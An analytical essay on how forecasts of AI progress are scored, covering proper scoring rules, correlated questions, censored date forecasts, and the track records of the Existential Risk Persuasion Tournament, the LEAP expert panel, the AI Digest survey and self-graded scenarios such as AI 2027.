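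*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) explains that the Brier score doesn't distinguish between forecasts that miss the true probability by the same distance in opposite directions. If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same expected score, though the first is a tenth of the true probability and the second is nearly twice it. Serafini and colleagues add that a forecast of zero has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Such cases are a sound objection to using the Brier score for rare disasters. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from them that the score cannot be trusted to choose between two forecasts, which is too sweeping because some decisions depend on absolute errors.

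Averaging scores across rare and common events can also hide skill at predicting the rare ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows only the base rate for the others has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but lowers her score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.1. The log score reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it, so testers should report results for rare events separately.

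### The infinite penalty

A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, however accurate her other forecasts are. This happened with one of the Italian earthquake forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score where it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low, because the penalty makes forecasters think hard about small numbers. Forecasting zero means claiming certainty, and people who do that about AI accidents should arguably be penalized heavily when they are wrong. But an infinite penalty makes the rest of the record useless for ranking, and a typing error can cause one.

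Capping the log score's penalty can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, cut the score off at −10, and Bracher and colleagues note that this made it improper. Once an outcome's probability is below e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, lowering it to zero doesn't worsen the score, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by moving that probability to a likelier outcome.

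A safer method is to limit the probabilities forecasters can give instead of limiting their scores. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Forecasters whose beliefs lie in that range still maximize their expected score by reporting them honestly, but those who think an event has a 0.01% chance have to report 0.1%. Testing forecasts of catastrophes would require a much lower minimum.

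Mistakes in the outcome record also limit how well we can score forecasts of rare events. If 1% of questions resolve wrongly, whether or not the event happened, an event with a true probability of 0.1% will appear in the record about 1.1% of the time. Forecasters then get the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by forecasting 1.1%, because the score is calculated from the record. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions resolved with an AI search tool, which would make the record useless for testing forecasts of one in a thousand.

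### When one release settles twenty questions

All these sample sizes assume independent questions, and questions about AI rarely are. Suppose twenty questions each ask whether any system will exceed 80% on a different benchmark by the end of December. One forecaster gives every question a probability of 80%, and another gives 40%. In November a company releases a much stronger model, and all twenty resolve yes. If every outcome depended on that release, the forecasters disagreed about a single event, and the result favors the first by odds of two to one. Treating the questions as independent gives the first a lead of 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, on the log score, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one.

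Correlation leaves a proper score proper, but it makes the results look much more certain than they are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper about drawing repeated answers from AI models, gives a formula for the effective sample size that also applies here. If every pair among n questions has correlation ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Strictly, ρ is the correlation between the forecasters' score differences on the two questions. With ρ = 0.05, the 213 questions in the accident example are worth 18. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.05 no number of questions is ever worth more than 20. Even a correlation of 0.01 sets the limit at 100, less than half of what the example needs.

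Real questions come in clusters, so testers can get more information by choosing questions from different clusters. If the correlation between questions is 0.2, fifty questions about the same model release provide less information than five independent ones. Testers would learn more from ten unrelated questions spread over different years, companies and subjects.

Metaculus acknowledges that questions in a tournament on one topic, such as AI progress, are highly correlated by design. For a tournament of AI forecasting programs, it proposed giving each question in a group of N related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions together count as 1.5 questions, and twenty count as about 4.2. When Metaculus applied these weights to the leaderboard, one program rose from 13th to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only 1.5.

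The formula is a rule of thumb, and a combined weight of 4.2 would still be far too high for the twenty benchmark questions above. Metaculus says it knows of no fully objective way to set the weights. Testers therefore have to fix them before the outcomes are known, because otherwise they could choose weights that change the ranking. For some groups of questions, a better solution is to ask one numerical question instead. For example, testers can ask for a distribution of a benchmark result and score it once with CRPS, rather than ask whether the result will exceed 60%, 70% and 80%.

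Questions that share a cause also give gamblers a better chance of winning. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasters in September 2024 answering many questions that depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible results, while a gambler assumes one winner and answers every question accordingly. The gambler's expected score is worse, but the chance of an excellent score is about even, so the leader in a large field is probably a gambler who guessed right. An AI tournament would have the same problem if most of its questions depended on whether progress continued at its recent pace. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

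### Questions about dates

Many AI forecasts concern when something will happen, such as the year a system will first do a certain job as well as a person. People often answer with a single probability, e.g., 80% by 2040. Two forecasters who agree on that number can disagree about every year before it:

| Probability that it has happened by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
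| Forecaster A | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Forecaster B | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 80% |

Testers can never distinguish A from B using the last column alone. With the full distributions, they can compare the two at the start of 2031 by adding up each one's Brier scores for the first four dates. If the event has not happened by then, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.04. If it happened during 2029, A scores 0.68 and B scores 1.54.

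This is a yearly version of the method in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026). The method calculates CRPS only up to a cut-off date, which keeps it proper for the period it covers. In the equivalent log score, a forecast receives the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the event's date if the event has happened by the cut-off, or the logarithm of the probability it gave to a later date if it hasn't.

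Leaving out pending events is a serious mistake because it favours forecasters who predict events too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that failed after six months on average, then scored forecasters after four months on only the 21% that had already failed. A forecaster who consistently predicted failures too early scored 0.24, while one who used the same information correctly scored 0.32 (lower is better). When all 10,000 products were included, using a proper score cut off at six months, the correct forecaster won by 0.23 to 0.28. Scoring forecasts only on the AI milestones reached so far would similarly favour people who expect everything to happen soon.

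Taggart and colleagues also proved that no score of this kind works for an expected date when some events are still pending, because the average depends on what happens after the cut-off. Medians and other quantiles do not have this problem. Testers should therefore ask forecasters for the years by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and let them put some probability on "never".

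Questions that stay open while people update their forecasts also need a rule for early resolution. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the life of a question, and gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. This question can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the average stopped at the landing, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100%, when only a yes could end the question, and lowering the forecast towards the deadline. Metaculus prevents this by including the remaining days in the average, with a score of zero.

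### Matching the score to the question

For yes-or-no questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, such as whether a company will release a model by June, the choice between the Brier score and the log score matters little. The Brier score is safer when the outcome record may contain mistakes, because one wrong resolution can worsen a forecaster's score on that question by at most 1. For accidents and other rare events, the log score is better, provided that testers set a minimum forecast probability in advance and can check the outcomes carefully. Its drawback is that a few events will decide the ranking, but this is largely true of any score when events are rare.

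CRPS suits benchmark results, as do quantile scores if forecasters give only a few quantiles. If the result is 80%, someone who planned for 70% is much better prepared than someone who planned for 50%. Unlike the log score, CRPS takes this into account. The argument for the log score is stronger when testers want to know which theory of AI progress is right, because the log score measures how probable each theory made the data. CRPS is in the units of the question, so testers have to rescale it before averaging scores for benchmark points with scores for numbers of incidents.

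When incidents are few and forecasters give only an expected number, the Poisson score is better than squared error because it is sensitive to relative differences between small numbers. Asking for full distributions is better still, because forecasters can then allow for one cause producing many incidents at once. For forecasts of dates, the cut-off version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) lets testers score forecasts on the years that have already passed. The ranking can change with the cut-off, so testers have to choose the cut-off beforehand.

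Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. This shows whether a lead depends on the choice of score, but it also lets each forecaster claim to have won on whichever of the three favors them. Metaculus warns that once results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer. Testers can prevent this by naming in advance the one score that will decide the ranking.

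## How tournaments and expert panels have done on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the AI studies most similar to CSEP's experiments. It chose the participants, defined the questions in detail and recorded dated answers before anyone knew the outcomes. The studies are a large tournament in 2022, a panel that has answered questions roughly monthly since 2025, and two smaller projects on AI and biological risk.

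### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record on short-term questions. The organisers wanted to know what each group thought about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, and whether argument would bring their views closer together. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the accuracy results, it gave 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and the institute's count is probably correct.

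Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and again in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, plus a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

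According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They also rewarded persuasive arguments and good guesses about what other participants would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

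Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was unusually worried about AI, as saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, so his account is weak evidence about the whole group, but "expert" in this tournament clearly did not mean someone who builds AI systems.

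### Four results on AI progress

The 59 questions become 172 in the institute's later count, apparently because many of them covered several dates. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group put on what actually happened in four cases:

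| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this overstates the evidence because the questions were not independent. All four results came from the same few years of progress in language models.

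If one cause had decided all four results, they would count as about one result, and the ratio would be between 2.2 and 3.7. If the correlation is 0.5, which is only a guess, the effective-sample-size formula counts the four questions as 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio is about 5 to 1.

The benchmark ratios have another weakness. A benchmark score can take many values, so the probability of "the achieved outcome" must refer to a range. If it means a score at least as high as the real one, as seems likely, the comparison favours forecasters who expected high scores. A forecaster certain that AI would score 100% on all three benchmarks would have beaten both groups, however low the real scores were. CRPS would have penalised that forecast for its distance from the real scores.

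The gap may not reflect a lasting disagreement about AI progress either. According to a tournament finding quoted in Astral Codex Ten, the two groups' forecasts for the same three benchmarks in 2030 differed little or not at all. The experts seem to have expected the same high scores eventually, only somewhat sooner.

### Accuracy across all topics

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the tournament as a whole. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

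In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts forecast faster technical progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may not have been the same people in both fields, so this is only a pattern in a few questions.

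Individual participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But they did not beat either of two reference forecasts that need no expertise, "no change" and "the trend continues".

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change did well on those questions, but it would have failed badly on MATH and MMLU, where scores rose even faster than the experts expected. A comparison pooled over all topics therefore cannot show whether people or trend lines are better at forecasting AI.

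The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals were. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose three people give 10%, 30% and 80% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) average 0.447, while their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The mean forecast's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the individual scores. The median usually helps in practice, but it can do worse than that average, as it does in this example with a score of 0.49. Neither method can correct an error that most participants share, such as underestimating language models.

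The tournament was a prospective test. It can show how these groups did over about two and a half years on a mixture of topics, but it provides little evidence about who is right on long-term risk, because beliefs about that risk were unrelated to short-term accuracy.

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

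### A panel that answers every month

A single tournament records opinion at one moment, and this one ended just before public interest in AI surged. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead puts new questions to the same people roughly every month, with waves planned through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Not everyone takes part in every wave, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

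For many numerical questions, panellists give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, so testers can use the quantile score once the outcomes are known. These answers show that individual experts are very unsure. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within individuals and 51% to disagreement between them. Comparing only group medians therefore ignores most of the information in the panel's forecasts.

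Forecasts can be harder to score when the baseline shown to forecasters is later revised. On one early question, the median expert forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Panellists had seen a baseline of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If panellists had reasoned in multiples of the baseline, the correction would double many of their forecasts. CSEP's testers face the same difficulty when earthquake catalogues are revised.

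The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet, but it has compared some forecasts with early results. In the fourth wave (20 November to 20 December 2025), panellists forecast the highest accuracy AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

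The forecast missed by a wide margin, but the test was small. A reader commented that it contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two problems. If the 15 were a random sample of similar problems, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast should still be judged against the published score, since that is what it was meant to predict, but the score is a noisy measure of ability.

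In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

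In May, the new result had therefore already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and nearly reached the other two. But the survey stayed open for three more days, so late respondents could have known about it. A strict prospective test would exclude their answers, or at least report them separately.

### The Millennium Prize forecast and the bias in early results

In the second wave, panellists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the panel answered. The experts' median estimate was 60%. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%.

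If the question resolves yes, the median forecast of 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, a forecast of 81% gets 0.04, and one of 30% gets 0.49. A yes would favour an expert who said 81% over one who said 30% by 2.7 to 1, but it would favour the median forecast over a coin toss by only 1.2 to 1. As with Parkfield, one event, even a spectacular one, can't show much about a method.

The 60% figure also covers only the final date, so even if the question resolves yes, the result could not show whether the panel foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

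Judging LEAP by its first results also introduces a bias, because it leaves out questions that are still open. A question about 2030 or 2040 can resolve at any time if AI progress is fast, but only at the deadline if progress is slow, so early results contain too many underestimates of AI. The LiveCodeBench and METR results both have this bias. The underestimates are real, since a capability expected in 2030 arrived in 2025, but nobody can estimate the panel's average error from such cases.

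### What repeated questions can show before the deadline

LEAP questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can learn from changes in their answers before the long-term questions resolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questions may help to separate genuine changes of mind from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. With separate surveys, a shift in the average may only mean that different people replied.

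In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 corresponds to a technology such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their rating by no more than one level.

A forecaster who uses evidence well cannot predict which way she will revise a forecast, because if she could, she should revise it now. One upward revision is consistent with this. But if the panel's averages rose wave after wave, that would suggest panellists were reacting too slowly, and the pattern would be visible long before 2040. It would not prove they were too slow, since a run of surprising news can push good forecasters in one direction for a while.

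Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies, some of whom have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. LEAP can score its panellists' forecasts, but not those of executives who have not given probabilities for the same questions.

People can also disagree about how to describe unaltered forecasts. The fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, covered when AI would overtake superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected to the word "bullish" in the institute's summary and argued that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on superforecasters, but readers could check its complaint against the recorded answers.

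### AI and biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that language models had reached various abilities. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at first, and 1.5% assuming that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

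Most participants thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably met a second of the study's thirteen conditions, which concerned long written questions about biological threats.

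An error of at least five years on such a short forecast is serious, but it applies to one or two of the thirteen conditions, and these drew attention because models met them early. The institute also helped establish the outcome of a question it had set, which is less independent than CSEP's use of an existing earthquake catalogue, though nothing suggests that this affected the result. The study cannot show whether 1.5% was a good estimate of the danger, because a year without an epidemic would be about as likely if the risk were 0.3%.

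A later project produced the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results were available, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast the share of each group that would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared their median forecasts with the results:

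| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Five of 76 people succeeded in the internet-only group, and 4 of 77 succeeded in the language-model group. With so few successes, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 2% to 15% for the internet-only group and from about 1% to 13% for the language-model group. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group could therefore have been right, but the forecast of 27% for the language-model group was clearly too high. The superforecasters' forecast of 16% for the language-model group was also above the interval.

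This trial was in some ways a better test than the benchmark questions. It had a fixed end, so its results could show fast or slow progress equally well, and random assignment made the comparison between the trial's two groups fair. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, but the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

The two projects' findings are compatible. In the first, forecasters expected a model to take longer to do well on a written test than it did. In the second, forecasters overestimated how much models would help beginners with physical laboratory work. Raising every AI forecast to correct for the first error would have made the second one worse.

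## How open surveys and scorecards written afterwards judge AI forecasts

Anyone could answer the survey that the website AI Digest opened on 30 November 2024, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants. By the time the survey closed on 20 January 2025, 421 people had answered at least part of it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out its eleven questions, all about the end of 2025. Five were about benchmarks, four were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models are, and the other two were about company revenue and public concern over technology. Similar contests had been held before, including one on benchmark scores that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. Within a year, AI far exceeded that contest's forecasts for competition mathematics.

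The organisers recruited through social media, a mailing list and their own contacts, so most respondents already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The results therefore apply to a young group that expected unusually fast AI progress, not to experts or the public in general.

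### Seven numbers for the end of 2025

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
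| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results, and all five beat a reference forecast of no change. For public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the median. Among the benchmarks, the median forecast was least accurate for Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny.

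The FrontierMath forecast was less accurate than it looks, because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters in the earlier group and 275 in the later one. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the median would have been about 10%. A testing centre would score the two groups separately, since they had different information.

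Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting value. The organisers' figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI later put the three companies' revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure could explain roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from growth that few respondents expected.

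Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had forecast $17 billion, probably by multiplying the starting value she was given. She also overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She therefore overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated practical use, the opposite of the errors people are usually thought to make.

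Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained it, close to the target. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. All the ranges for one question are scored against the same outcome, so this tests calibration on at most seven events.

### Risk ratings and timelines

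The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating to medium for cybersecurity, 65% to medium for model autonomy, and 30% to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The organisers resolved all three as yes. They voided a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped the category.

The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The average improves to 0.14 without the question about biological and similar weapons, which the organisers had at first expected to leave unresolved. Three related questions from one company are too few to show whether these respondents can forecast risk.

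People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI reports an average score of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second on a leaderboard that runs from about −6 to 2 (p = 0.39). The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, suggested that if the benchmark forecasts were accurate, human-level AI would "naively" be on track for 2030, the median respondent's date. This inference is weak because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as well. Some of them expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean much for real work.

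### Choosing forecasts after the outcomes

A scorecard written afterwards can cover far more forecasts than any survey, but its author chooses which forecasts to include when many outcomes are already known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

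Todd included his own record. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. By his count, three of his formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also reviewed numbers from an article he had published in March 2025, which he notes were not formal forecasts.

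In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) showed nearly the opposite result in September 2026. This anonymous website tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". Of the five predictions that had been settled, only the one forecasting a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four all overestimated the pace of AI progress, including claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021.

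The two scorecards can disagree even if both are factually accurate. Predictions that get a lot of attention are usually bold, and bold predictions about AI tend to expect progress too soon, so a list of them will contain many overestimates. Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys, where the typical answer is more cautious. Readers can't tell from either list what share of all AI forecasts underestimated progress.

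The date of a review also matters because, as in LEAP's early results, forecasts that were too low settle before those that were too high. Suppose ten of twenty forecasts for the end of a year will prove too low and ten too high. By October, the real numbers may have passed six of the low ones, and a reviewer who lists only the settled cases will find six underestimates and no overestimates, even though the forecasters had no bias. Todd's review came out ten weeks before the deadline for many of its forecasts. He mentions a possible overestimate, his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026, but nobody could settle it in October.

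Graders can judge a forecast before its deadline has passed. In a discussion of *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the website LessWrong, one forecaster pointed out that his prediction had not yet expired.

### Grading one's own scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. It contains many numbers but generally no probabilities for them, so proper scoring rules do not apply. The project instead estimates the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast.

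| Date of grading | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | A LessWrong reader | About one month behind |
| February 2026 | Two of the scenario's authors | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| July 2026 | The same two authors, provisionally | About 75% |
| August 2026 | The same two authors and a colleague | About 70–90% |

The reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called the predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated". Despite the enthusiastic wording, its result was much like the forecasters' later ones, since progress was one month behind after roughly six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

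Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative about the pace of AI progress. This argument is reasonable, and it lowered their grade, but they chose the method after seeing the data. The choice affects the projected timeline. By their calculation, the events that the scenario places at the start of 2027 would begin in late 2027 at 65%, or around May 2027 at 84%.

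In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. One of the benchmark predictions was a clear miss: the scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the actual rise was about a fifth of the predicted one. Removing such a miss can raise the average even if progress hasn't sped up. Lifland and his colleagues also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public concern, the prediction they got most wrong. They may be right that the poll is a poor measure, but forecasters rarely look for a better one when the original makes their forecast look accurate.

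In some cases the authors had to estimate the outcome too. The scenario predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, which no public source measures reliably. After publication, a METR study led them to lower their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 then roughly matched their original assumption for the start of the scenario, so they graded progress on this measure as far behind the prediction. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said it wished it had better estimates.

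An outside assessment does not remove these problems if it uses the authors' figures. The newsletter Second Thoughts reported a score of 80% from the authors' grading as the result for revenue. One of the authors replied that the score was an average of the results for revenue and company valuations, and that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario.

The authors showed some restraint in grading themselves. They published their calculations, reported 65% when they could have led with 84%, and judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be "more of a miss". The AI Digest survey had a similar conflict of interest. Eli Lifland entered it while also deciding how its questions resolved and choosing the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard. Anonymity kept him from publicly claiming a good rank, but he still had some discretion over everyone's scores, including those of three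 named colleagues who came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

### What a vague claim allows

On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a scenario in detail is still valuable, even if a particular detail is unlikely. Some of the scenario's sentences were still vague. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its statement that in 2025 "AIs function more like employees" as fairly accurate, while AI Forecast Ledger marked a similar claim, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss. The graders were judging the same year and the same products. But neither claim specified how many companies had to use agents, or for what, so the grade depended on what each grader thought "employee" or "workforce" implied.

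*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* discloses that one of its grades depends on how broadly a claim is read. The claim, from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was about whether advanced AI would stay proprietary. It was still true if read narrowly, to cover only the most advanced models. The scorecard used a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depend on it, and gave the claim a worse grade as a result.

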